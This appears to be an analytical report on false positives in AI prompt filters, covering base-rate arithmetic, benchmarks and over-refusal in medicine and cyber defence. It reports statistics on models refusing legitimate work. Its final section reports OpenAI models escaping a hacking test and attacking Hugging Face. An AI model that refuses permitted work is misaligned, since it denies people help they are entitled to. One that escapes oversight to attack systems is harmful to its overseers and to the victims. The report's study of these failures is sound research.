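| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

The last column is the filter's precision. With a base rate of b, the formula is:

precision = (TPR · b) / [TPR · b + FPR · (1 − b)]

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Overlooking the base rate, b, when interpreting a positive result is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied the same calculation to a computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every intrusion. He feared that the security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. A prompt filter acts on every alarm automatically, so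 its false alarms block users' harmless prompts.

Low precision alone doesn't show that a filter does more harm than good. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong block, catching 95 harmful prompts prevents as much harm as 95,000 wrong blocks cause, far more than the 10,000 in the first row. If a miss does only 10 times as much harm, catching those 95 prompts prevents only as much harm as 950 wrong blocks cause. The service would then be better off with no filter than with either of the filters in the first two rows, although the second does only slightly more harm than good.

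Precision depends heavily on the assumed base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that try to predict an AI model's misbehaviour, uses 8%, a figure for malicious user queries that it describes as only a proxy. At that rate, the filter in the first row would have a precision of 89%. Precision also depends on the mix of harmless prompts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was 11.7% if all the other cases were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

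Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing filters, contain a far larger share of harmful prompts than ordinary traffic. With the same error rates, the filter in the first row has an F1 score of 0.97 at a base rate of 50% and 0.02 at a base rate of 0.01%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1 for this reason and reports how much harm a monitor catches while flagging less than 10% of harmless cases. That limit may be acceptable for a system that passes cases to human reviewers, but a filter that blocked 10% of harmless prompts in the example above would stop about 100,000 of them.

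The base rate also affects how to interpret a provider's priorities. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how a Google team set the threshold for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team chose the threshold with the lowest weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts and 5 for misses. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a one-point rise in the false-positive rate affects 9,999 times as many prompts as a one-point rise in the miss rate. With one test set of each kind, a single miss is therefore treated as about 1,000 times as bad as a single wrong block, even though the false-positive rate has ten times the weight.

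### From prompts to sessions

A user who sends 20 prompts in a session gives the filter 20 chances to make a mistake. If each harmless prompt has a probability f of being blocked, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrong block in n prompts is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

With a false-positive rate of 1%, about 18% of harmless 20-prompt sessions contain at least one wrong block. With a rate of 0.1%, about 2% do. If 5% of these sessions contain a wrong block, the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%.

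False-positive rates per prompt and per run are easy to confuse. *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, counts a harmless run as a false positive if the filter intervenes at any step. A 5% rate measured this way is much better than 5% per prompt, which would interrupt about 64% of harmless 20-prompt sessions.

In practice, errors on one person's prompts are correlated, because a classifier's score depends on the text and one person's prompts tend to share a subject and vocabulary. A user who rephrases a blocked question will often get a similar score. If the filter checks a whole conversation or an attached file, the passage that caused one block may also cause the next. Sharma and colleagues' classifier wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one exam collection and 26.05% in a more advanced one, so a research chemist could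 face many more wrong blocks than a pupil.

Suppose that 1,000 people each send 20 harmless prompts and the filter blocks 50 of the 20,000, or 0.25%. If the errors are scattered, nearly 50 people have one interruption each. If the errors all fall on ten people, each of them has five interruptions, and only 1% of sessions contain a block. When errors cluster like this, the formula for independent errors overstates how many people the filter interrupts and understates how often it interrupts some of them.

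Google's choice of weights may add to this clustering. Google gave wrong blocks on harmless security questions a weight of only 2 because it considered occasional errors there acceptable. The probe it selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.71% of harmless security prompts. If errors were independent within each group, about 13% of 20-prompt sessions of ordinary questions would contain at least one wrong flag, compared with 75% of sessions of only security questions. A low weight makes sense if these questions are a small part of all traffic, but they may be most of what a security professional asks.

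### The "no free lunch" hypothesis

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, turn the trade-off into a general claim about filters, which they call guardrails. They define residual risk as the probability that a filter accepts content that is harmful:

residual risk = P(accept | harmful)

The formula for residual risk is the false-negative rate. The written description also includes the chance that the model generates the harmful content, but the formula leaves that out. Under this formula, a service that receives one harmful request a year could have the same residual risk as one that receives thousands a day.

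Usability loss has two parts, the false-positive rate and the average delay that the filter adds:

P(reject | harmless) and E[Δt]

A separate quantity, utility impact, measures how much less useful the filtered answer is than the original:

E[U(y) − U(y′)]

Here y is the model's answer, y′ is what the user receives, and U is a measure of usefulness chosen for the application. A block-or-allow filter either leaves the answer intact or removes it, so for harmless prompts the formula largely counts the wrong blocks again, weighted by the value of the lost answers. That weighting could distinguish the doctor from the curious user, which the false-positive rate does not.

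One hypothesis is that any attempt to minimise the remaining risk will necessarily make the system less useful or harder to use. This almost has to be true for a single classifier with an adjustable threshold, because lowering the threshold can only add blocks. The hypothesis also covers redesigning the filter or replacing it with another.

To test whether filters that block fewer harmless prompts miss more attacks, Kumar and colleagues ran 22 filters and configurations on five collections of attacks and five of mostly harmless prompts. Some products fit this pattern. Microsoft's Azure filter, for example, had a perfect F1 score on PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, but an F1 score of 0.010 on one collection of attacks. However, the published results include only one setting for each configuration, so they compare different classifiers and don't show what happens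 when a provider moves a threshold.

In the closest test to adjusting a single filter, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was given three sets of instructions. Replacing simple instructions with detailed ones raised its F1 score on all five attack collections, in one case from 0.778 to 0.862, and changed its scores on the harmless collections by no more than 0.013. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the attack scores again, but its score on PHTest, a harmless collection, fell from 0.957 to 0.821, and the checks took three to four times as long.

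One comparison counts against a strict version of the hypothesis. With simple instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched or beat OpenAI's moderation service on all ten collections. Its only disadvantage was speed, taking 0.58 seconds on the harmless collections compared with 0.26 for OpenAI's service. This result fits the hypothesis only because the hypothesis counts delay as a loss of usability.

The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they rate as balanced, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. It would also need to report the rates of missed harmful prompts and blocked harmless prompts separately, because a hospital choosing a filter couldn't work out from F1 scores how many of its staff's harmless prompts each product would block.

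## Why harmless prompts are blocked

The threshold determines how many harmless prompts a filter blocks, but not why some score much higher than others. Filters block harmless prompts for four main reasons: the prompt contains alarming words, its topic resembles a forbidden one, the filter lacks information about the user or their purpose, or the provider has chosen to leave a margin of safety. More than one reason can apply to the same prompt, and better training removes only some of them.

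### Four causes

A filter that relies on the word "bomb" would block a pupil's harmless question, "How can I not bomb the test at school?" (an example from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026). Classifiers can learn to rely on such words because the words appear more often in harmful training examples than in harmless ones. Developers can correct this by adding harmless examples that contain the same words, as Anthropic did with the harmless list for its Constitutional Classifiers. Training works well for the pupil's question because the rest of the sentence shows what "bomb" means.

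A nursing student's question about how nerve agents affect the body is harder to classify because it really is about a chemical weapon. It is harmless because the student wants to understand the symptoms, not produce the agent. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error on a less dangerous topic. OpenAI's filter model gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a harmless question about investment products because it misclassified a general overview as unqualified financial advice. Training can reduce these errors too, but the developer needs harmful and harmless examples on the same topic, and often an expert to tell them apart.

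Sometimes a prompt doesn't contain enough information to show whether the request is harmful. Someone who asks how to get into a locked phone may have inherited it from a parent or stolen it, and the question is the same either way. Training can teach a classifier how often such questions are harmful, but not whether a particular person asking one inherited the phone or stole it.

A provider that worries more about missing harmful prompts than about blocking harmless ones may set a low threshold for blocking. This creates a margin of safety that catches harmless prompts, such as the parent's question about household cleaners. A provider can also build a margin into its policy, for example by blocking every question about a dangerous virus, including one about how the virus got its name. Anthropic keeps a margin of this kind in biology, which a later section describes. The user still experiences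 a wrong block, but the filter is working as intended. A more accurate classifier leaves fewer harmless prompts inside the margin, but better training doesn't change the provider's choice to have one.

Users can rarely tell why a prompt was blocked, and the filter's explanation may not help. Wu and colleagues compared explanations from four filter models with the passages that a benchmark's annotators, mostly language models, had marked as evidence. On prompts, the best filter scored 11.68% for word overlap, where 100% is a perfect match. Extra words lower the score, so a correct but long explanation would score poorly.

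### The argument from identical prompts

The locked phone illustrates a general limit of prompt filters. A filter that receives only the text of a prompt must make the same decision for identical prompts. People with opposite purposes sometimes send the same prompt. If the right decision depends on the purpose, the filter must be wrong about one of them, however well it is trained.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, expresses the dependence as a formula:

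H = h(T, I, C)

A stateless prompt filter judges a request by its text alone, but whether the request is harmful also depends on the user's intent and on context, such as the user's role, their target and whether they have permission. When two users send the same text with different intent or context, one request can be harmful and the other harmless. The filter must give both the same verdict, so if it blocks the harmful request, it also blocks the harmless one.

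Suppose that 1,000 people send the phone question word for word, and that 950 of them own the phone and 50 stole it. If the filter allows the question, it makes 50 errors, all misses. If it blocks the question, it makes 950 errors, all wrong blocks. Choosing at random doesn't help, because blocking half of each group produces 25 misses and 475 wrong blocks. In general, if a share q of the people who send a text have a harmful purpose, the lowest possible error rate on that text is

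min(q, 1 − q)

In this example, training can lower a filter's error rate to 5% but no further. A provider that considers allowing a harmful prompt more than 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one would still block all 1,000 prompts.

Users can explain their purpose in the prompt, for instance that the phone belonged to their late father. This changes the text, so the filter can allow the new version and block the original. But a thief can type the same explanation, and the filter then again receives identical text from both users. Stating a purpose helps only if a false statement is harder to make than a true one. Schwarz therefore suggests that systems use verified evidence of a user's role, ownership or permission, because a prompt can't prove any of these.

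Computer security has long had a version of this problem. Schwarz cites work by Hofmeyr and colleagues on a monitor that tracked how privileged programs behaved. The monitor could miss an intruder who used someone else's credentials, because the programs would still behave normally.

The argument proves that some errors are unavoidable, but not that there are many. For the bread question, q is close to zero, and so is the minimum error. A long prompt from a malware analyst that includes log files and the name of an internal server is unlikely to match anything a criminal sends, so the argument applies mainly to short, general questions on dual-use subjects. Nobody knows how often people with opposite purposes send the same question, and a benchmark that gives each text a single label can't measure this.

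### Whether to judge the answer instead

One objection is that the sender's purpose shouldn't matter. The filter exists to keep dangerous content from reaching anyone, so its verdict should depend on what the answer would contain. Instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are too dangerous to give even to an honest chemist. On this view, two people who send the same prompt should get the same verdict, and that verdict can be right for both.

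Many filter policies take roughly this approach. Anthropic's constitution lists kinds of content, and Schwarz labelled the test requests by the action they asked for, not by any hidden motive. The objection holds when almost anyone could do harm with the answer, or when almost no one could.

Filtering answers by their content works less well when the answers are dual-use. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to unlock a phone, and 950 of them own the phone. If the policy forbids such instructions, blocking all 1,000 requests counts as correct, even though 950 owners go without help. For other answers, the content alone doesn't determine the danger. A home address is useful to a florist but dangerous in the hands of a stalker, and the address doesn't show which of them asked for it.

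A prompt filter also runs before the model answers, so it can't assess the answer in the way the objection requires. The model might have told the person with the locked phone to take proof of purchase to the manufacturer, which would help an heir but do little for a thief. A filter that checks the prompt and the answer together could allow that reply.

Wang and colleagues tested whether filters wrongly block fewer harmless prompts when they check the AI's answer along with the prompt. They used 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. WildGuard wrongly blocked more than 10% of them when it checked the prompt alone, and less than 5% when it checked both. Llama Guard and GuardReasoner also made fewer wrong blocks when they had the answer. The survey calls the combined check "session-level", but the improvement here came from including the answer, not earlier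 turns.

The improvement reduced protection only slightly. Across nine types of attack on Meta's Llama 3 8B, an average of 14.3% of attacks succeeded when WildGuard checked only the prompt, and 15.8% succeeded when it also checked the answer. Checking the answer also adds delay, because the filter has to wait for the model to finish writing.

Filters don't always judge answers better than prompts. In Wu and colleagues' tests, 14 of 18 filter models performed best on prompts, with an average F1 score of 75.75% for prompts and 70.53% for answers. These results may differ from the survey's because Wu and colleagues included harmful prompts that the main model had safely refused. A filter could wrongly flag such a refusal because of the prompt before it, an error that OR-Bench's harmless prompts can't produce. The survey's result therefore supports reading the answer to reduce wrong blocks, but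 it doesn't show that this is a better test of safety in general.

### Tests with prompts that look dangerous

Ordinary prompts reveal little about over-blocking, because most filters allow nearly all of them. Researchers therefore collect harmless prompts that a crude filter would block. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, contains 250 of them, along with 200 harmful prompts so that a filter can't do well by allowing everything. OR-Bench contains 80,000 harmless prompts. Both were designed to find language models that refuse too much, but they can also test filters.

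In the survey's tests on OR-Bench, a version of the SelfDefend filter that looks for harmful parts of a prompt blocked 22.1% of harmless prompts, the highest rate of any filter. A second version, which first summarises what the user is trying to do, blocked fewer. No filter blocked more than 8.3% of 805 ordinary instructions from another collection.

Islam and colleagues designed their filter, LR-Guard, to consider innocent readings. Their earlier filter, ARBITER, writes out the strongest case that a prompt is safe, then the strongest case that it is unsafe, then a comparison of the two. LR-Guard learns to do the same with internal values instead of written text. It uses 32 special tokens, eight for each case and 16 for the comparison, and processes them all at once. This reduced the average time per prompt from 9.8 seconds to 0.5.

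On XSTest, LR-Guard wrongly blocked 10 harmless prompts (a false-positive rate of 4.0%), and ARBITER wrongly blocked 12 (4.8%). But LR-Guard missed nine harmful prompts while ARBITER missed six, so the test doesn't show that either is better. It does show that LR-Guard, the faster method, kept most of ARBITER's accuracy.

The version of LR-Guard in that test was trained on a collection called WildGuardMix. Islam and colleagues trained two more versions on other collections and tested each version on all three collections. The table gives their false-positive rates.

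| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 16.46% | 17.92% | 4.43% |
| WildGuardMix | 40.11% | 6.08% | 5.34% |
| ToxicChat | 12.39% | 6.59% | 1.38% |

The version that wrongly blocked 4.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts blocked 40.11% of those in AEGIS2.0, a collection from Nvidia, so the XSTest result alone would be very misleading. Some of these blocks may reflect disagreement over what counts as harmful, because each collection has its own policy and labels. Training on AEGIS2.0 reduced the false-positive rate on its test prompts to 16.46%, but the share of harmful prompts missed rose from 5.95% to 9.74%. The version trained on ToxicChat had the lowest false-positive rate on AEGIS2.0 but missed 27.84% of the harmful prompts there. These figures come from one training run per version.

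A low rate of wrongly blocked prompts on XSTest also doesn't prove that a filter understands the difference between bombing a test and bombing a building. As a comparison for the main experiment, Schwarz trained two simple classifiers that count short sequences of words or characters and have no representation of what a sentence means. Even so, one wrongly blocked only 12 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, and the other only two. The classifiers may have relied on differences in style, since the harmful prompts in their training data came from a different collection.

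Wu and colleagues used more natural prompts. They randomly sampled harmless English and Chinese prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, using only those its creators had labelled safe. They added harmful prompts from a safety benchmark, for a total of 1,993. Three language models labelled each prompt by majority vote, and people reviewed a label only when none of the models that voted for it had accurately quoted the prompt in support.

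Among the 18 filter models, PolyGuard-8B had the best F1 score on prompts. It had one of the most balanced results, but still wrongly blocked 9.11% of the harmless prompts, about one in 11, and missed 9.58% of the harmful ones. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 wrongly blocked far more than they missed, while WildGuard, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard did the opposite. However, WildGuard had one of the higher false-positive rates on OR-Bench, so whether a filter seems too strict depends partly on the test prompts.

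Commercial filters vary just as much. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in showing that built-in filters fall short. Unit 42 completed the tests before March 10, 2025, so the platforms may have changed since. It sent each platform 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 that had previously got past a model's safeguards, with every adjustable filter at its strictest setting.

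| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) | Harmful prompts blocked (of 123) |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 1 | 65 |
| Platform 2 | 6 | 112 |
| Platform 3 | 131 | 114 |

Platform 3 blocked 125 more harmless prompts than Platform 2 but caught only two more harmful ones. That small gain in safety is a weak justification for so many more wrong blocks.

Platform 3 wrongly blocked 95 mathematics questions and 25 requests to review computer code. Mathematics questions seldom contain alarming words or concern a forbidden topic. Unit 42 blames the strict setting. If so, most of these blocks are part of the margin of safety, but Unit 42 didn't report results for looser settings that could confirm this. All three platforms wrongly blocked at least one code review. One blocked prompt was a Python script for charting data, and Unit 42 suspects that the filters misclassified features of ordinary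 code as an attack.

### Tests with matched pairs

XSTest's harmless prompts often share only a word with harmful ones. Schwarz tested a harder case, using 450 pairs of requests that share a topic and have a similar form. One request in each pair asks for something harmful, and the other asks for legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help spreading a malicious program and the other for help analysing it after an attack. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair.

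The classifiers in the study were linear probes on five openly available language models. Schwarz trained each probe on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones. To set the threshold, Schwarz scored another 100 harmful requests and chose the score that about 95 of them exceeded. Schwarz then used the same probes and thresholds for all the tests.

On XSTest, the probes wrongly blocked zero to three of the 250 harmless prompts. In the main group of 70 pairs, they blocked 66 to 70 of the harmful requests but also 48 to 69 of the harmless ones. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the broad test to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs.

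In 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, the probes scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner. But a filter has a single threshold for all topics, and some topics score higher than others. Suppose the harmful request scores 0.9 and the harmless one 0.8 in a pair about malware, while the scores are 0.6 and 0.5 in a pair about fraud. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request would also block the harmless malware request, so no threshold gets all four right.

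Moving the threshold helped only partly. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was still 22.9% to 32.9%. Other kinds of classifier trained on the same 200 requests had the opposite problem. They blocked at most 15 of the 70 harmless requests but caught only 14 to 47 of the harmful ones.

Better training data and methods made a large difference. Schwarz built another set of probes, called reference readouts, from a separate collection of 3,008 requests in 43 harmful and harmless categories. These caught 61 to 68 of the harmful requests but still blocked 9 to 18 of the 70 harmless ones, or 13% to 26% of legitimate work on these topics. On the requests used to set their thresholds, the same probes had blocked only one of 479 harmless requests. In the other three groups of pairs, they blocked 5% to 14% of the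 harmless requests, but the share of harmful requests they caught fell as low as 56%. Schwarz changed the data, the method and the format of the requests together, so it isn't clear which change helped most.

Classifiers trained directly on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests did best, with an average error of 3.6% to 11.4% on new pairs. This is the study's strongest evidence that training can reduce wrong blocks of harmless requests that share a topic with harmful ones. However, a simple word-counting classifier trained on the pairs also did well, with an average error of 12.1%. The language models that wrote the requests may have phrased the harmful and harmless ones in consistently different ways, and some of the classifiers' success could come from learning those differences.

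The labels also depend on one person's judgment. Schwarz checked them with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which agreed with 94.2% of the labels for individual requests but rated only 72.1% of the pairs as similar in form. The results apply to small probes on open models, not to deployed commercial filters. They also don't test the argument from identical prompts, because the two requests in each pair differ in wording. The probes had some of the information they needed but often failed to use it, a problem that training can address.

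### What the tests can't show about real traffic

None of these benchmarks gives the false-positive rate that a service's users experience. That rate depends on what share of their prompts resemble the difficult ones. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 20% of harmless prompts on dangerous topics. If one harmless prompt in 1,000 is on a dangerous topic, the overall rate is 0.12%. If one in 20 is, as might happen at a security company, it is about 1.1%.

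Small benchmarks also can't measure the low rates of wrong blocks that providers aim for. A filter that blocks none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts could still wrongly block up to 1.5% of prompts of that kind, according to Schwarz's 95% confidence interval. By the same method, showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,700 harmless prompts with no wrong blocks.

Wu and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by sampling real conversations, but they took only prompts already labelled safe. This excluded harmless prompts that had been wrongly labelled harmful, which other filters would probably also block. Providers' figures, such as Anthropic's 0.05%, come from real traffic but don't separate wrong blocks from correct ones. Separating them would require reviewing a sample of the blocked prompts, and even a careful reviewer couldn't tell from the text whether a question like the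 one about the locked phone was harmless.

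## What wrong blocks do in medicine and cyber defence

Emergency doctors ask about lethal doses because they treat overdoses, and security analysts ask how malicious programs work because they have to remove them. One criticism of block-or-allow filters is that they fail these people more often than other users, and at worse moments. The argument has three premises:

1. Some legitimate work uses the vocabulary of harm.
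2. Filters wrongly block this work more often than other harmless prompts.
3. A late or missing answer in this work can be very costly.

If all three are true, a low average false-positive rate can hide serious harm. Suppose a service receives a million harmless prompts a day and wrongly blocks 500 of them, a rate of 0.05%. Emergency doctors send 2,000 of the million prompts, and 200 of the 500 blocked prompts are theirs. If a wrong block does 100 units of harm to a doctor and 1 unit to anyone else, the total harm is 20,300 units, including 20,000 to doctors. If all 500 blocked prompts had come from other users, the total would have been 500 units at the same false-positive rate.

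Researchers have documented the vocabulary that specialist work shares with harmful requests, and have measured how often filters block some kinds of that work. The harm from those blocks is mostly inferred from how urgent the work is, with support from a few accounts of real incidents.

Alarming vocabulary is common in medicine. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of language models for healthcare, gives instructions for writing medically safe questions that sound dangerous. Its examples include drugs that "kill cancer cells", opioids in palliative care and the definition of a lethal dose of morphine. Harmless and harmful requests can also seek the same information. An anaesthetist needs to know the dose at which a sedative stops a patient's breathing in order to stay below it, but a poisoner could use the same figure.

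### Filters on medical questions

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests four filters on harmful and harmless medical prompts. Its benchmark, MedHarm, contains 1,100 harmful queries in ten categories, such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. Language models drafted the queries, and people with medical backgrounds rewrote them to sound realistic. About 40% include a professional pretext, such as needing the answer for a toxicology report. The harmless prompts are 1,000 questions from the US medical licensing exam.

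| Filter | Harmful queries blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 98.5% | 5.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 46.0% | 0.2% |

Llama Guard blocked about one exam question in 14, while OpenAI's model blocked one in 500 but missed more than half of the harmful queries. If errors were independent, a doctor who asked 20 such questions would have a 79% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once with Llama Guard and a 4% chance with OpenAI's model. The published results cover only one setting for each filter, and different thresholds might narrow the gap.

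Some of these figures are doubtful. An appendix gives lower false-positive rates for what seems to be the same test: 6.4% for Llama Guard, 1.3% for ShieldGemma and 0.1% for OpenAI's model. Two of the percentages for harmful queries also don't match the published counts. Granite Guardian's count of 1,063 out of 1,100 is 96.6%, and ShieldGemma's 1,044 is 94.9%. On either set of figures, OpenAI's model blocks the fewest harmful queries and the fewest harmless ones. But a hospital considering ShieldGemma can't tell whether it would wrongly block one harmless question in 19 or one in 77.

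The harmless questions that Llama Guard blocked include one about which drug combinations control terminal respiratory distress in palliative care. Another was about what infusion rates of fentanyl (a painkiller) and midazolam (a sedative) cause respiratory depression in intensive care, and how clinicians can prevent it. A third was about which substances cause a brief loss of consciousness and how easily screening misses them. A careful human might also hesitate over the third, which could come from a toxicologist or from someone planning an assault. All three read more like a clinician's own queries than exam questions. The exam covers the whole of medicine, so the 7.4% may understate how often the filter blocks questions about sedatives and poisons.

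MedHarm has no non-medical prompts, so it can't show that these filters block medicine more often than other subjects. Better evidence for this comes from other specialist fields. Google's cyberattack probe had a high error rate on harmless security prompts, as did Anthropic's early classifier on advanced chemistry.

The safety a hospital gains from a filter depends on the main model. Without a filter, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the harmful queries, and adding Llama Guard reduced this to 0.1%. For Mistral 7B, which refuses less often, the rate fell from 38.9% to 0.1%. If a hospital's staff sent 100,000 queries, 100 of them harmful, Llama Guard would wrongly block about 7,400 at the rates in the table. It would prevent one or two unsafe answers with Llama 3.1 (one for every 4,900 wrong blocks) and about 39 with Mistral (one for every 190).

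OpenAI's filter blocked 46% of the harmful queries but left Llama 3.1's rate of unsafe answers at 1.6%. Nearly all the queries it blocked must have been ones Llama 3.1 would have handled safely anyway. A filter's detection rate can therefore greatly overstate what it adds to a model that already refuses harmful queries well.

Li and colleagues also measured "safe helpfulness", which is high when a response omits the dangerous details but gives sound clinical guidance. On the harmful queries, Llama 3.1 scored 96.2 out of 100 on its own and 1.3 with Llama Guard added. Most of this drop comes from the blocked queries, which score 0 because a bare block gives no guidance. Llama Guard blocked 98.6% of the queries, so if the model scored 96.2 on the remaining 1.4%, the average would be about 1.3.

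The drop reflects a real loss for people who may be in danger, such as someone who asks how to take a fatal overdose. Without the filter, Llama 3.1 would usually withhold the method and offer some guidance, but with it, that person gets a stock refusal. A company could recover part of the loss by writing a more useful block message. The researchers scored only the harmful queries, so the drop doesn't show that doctors get worse answers to harmless questions.

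Models seem to refuse ordinary medical questions much less often. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often four commercial models explicitly refused such questions in nine languages, with 400 responses per language. GPT-4o refused 0.44%, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o's average hides higher rates in Zulu (2%) and Swahili (1.5%), which together account for 14 of its 16 refusals.

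Models refuse more often when they are asked to take an action. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a care robot. On average they refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Models that obeyed fewer harmful instructions didn't generally refuse more harmless ones, so safety doesn't seem to require these wrong refusals. Both studies measured refusals by models, so they can't show how often a separate filter would block the same requests.

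### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

The most detailed evidence from cyber defence also concerns refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The responses came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024. Because every prompt came from a defender, the researchers treated every refusal as wrong.

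The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rates varied even more by task.

| Task | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system more difficult to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained any of 11 security terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. The researchers call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they sorted the prompts by keyword and didn't match them for content, so prompts with these terms may also have asked for riskier things.

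The terms account for few of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 118 prompts contained any of the 11 terms, and that the models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals were for prompts with none of the terms. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. A classifier that used embeddings of the whole prompts had an AUROC of 0.827, compared with 0.572, little better than chance, for one that used only the security terms and statements of authorization.

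Most of the refusals therefore probably reflect a resemblance in topic, and teaching a model to tolerate particular words would prevent few of them. Summarizing the study in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) instead blames the models' reliance on surface vocabulary, but the study's own classifiers don't support that explanation.

The models more often refused defenders who said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of prompts with phrases such as "authorized" or "blue team", a common name for the defending side, compared with 11.6% of the rest. The rate was 50% for prompts that contained both a security term and one of these phrases, but that seems to be five refusals out of about ten prompts. Campbell reports that describing an attack already under way appeared to reduce refusals slightly, but gives no figures.

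To test whether the phrases caused the refusals, the researchers had a language model rewrite prompts without those phrases, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They describe the rewritten prompts as ones that had been refused. If they rewrote only those, the rate could not have risen, and some of the prompts might have received an answer on a second attempt even without the rewrite.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model may take a claim of permission as a sign that the request is sensitive, or it may have learned that attackers often make such claims. If attackers claim permission more often than defenders do, the claim should raise the estimated probability of harm. A dataset that contains only defenders' prompts can't show which group makes the claim more often.

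The refusal rates may be too high. The researchers found refusals by searching the responses for phrases such as "I can't help". In a check of 200 responses, the search counted 50% as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%. The sample can't have been representative, because the search found refusals in only 12.2% of all responses. There is therefore no simple way to correct the overall rate. Some refusals were reasonable given the information the model had. One student, who was training a team, wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. A provider with no proof that the competition existed might well want its model to decline.

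These percentages don't apply to prompt filters, which have their own training and thresholds, or to the models of 2026. But a filter that reads the same prompts still has to separate the same defenders from the same attackers, and their language overlaps. A block could also leave the user with less than a refusal would, because some responses the study counted as refusals included an explanation or generic guidance, and the model gives neither when a prompt is blocked.

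### Attackers with unfiltered models

In July 2026 an automated attacker broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models. This meant submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, on the company's own computers. With AI's help, the team did in hours what would usually take days.

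In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. She quotes Hugging Face's later report that the models "refused a large part of that work", which implies that they did some of it. The accounts mention both blocks and refusals, so it is unclear how often a separate filter was responsible.

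It is also unclear how much time the team lost. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, claims that switching models delayed the response. In its disclosure, Hugging Face doesn't report a delay, but it does mention that the switch had the advantage of keeping the attack data, and the credentials in it, on its own systems.

Other defenders have similar complaints. A practitioner named Krell says in the security news outlet SC Media that he still uses Opus 4.6 for security work because the safeguards on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis. Cisco Talos calls such friction a "safety penalty" that affects only defenders, because attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them or remove the safety training from one with public weights.

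The Hugging Face attack is an unusual example of this imbalance. The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities. SANS, a security training organisation, explains that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test. The case therefore shows safeguards obstructing a defender, but it doesn't show criminals gaining an advantage by choosing an unfiltered model.

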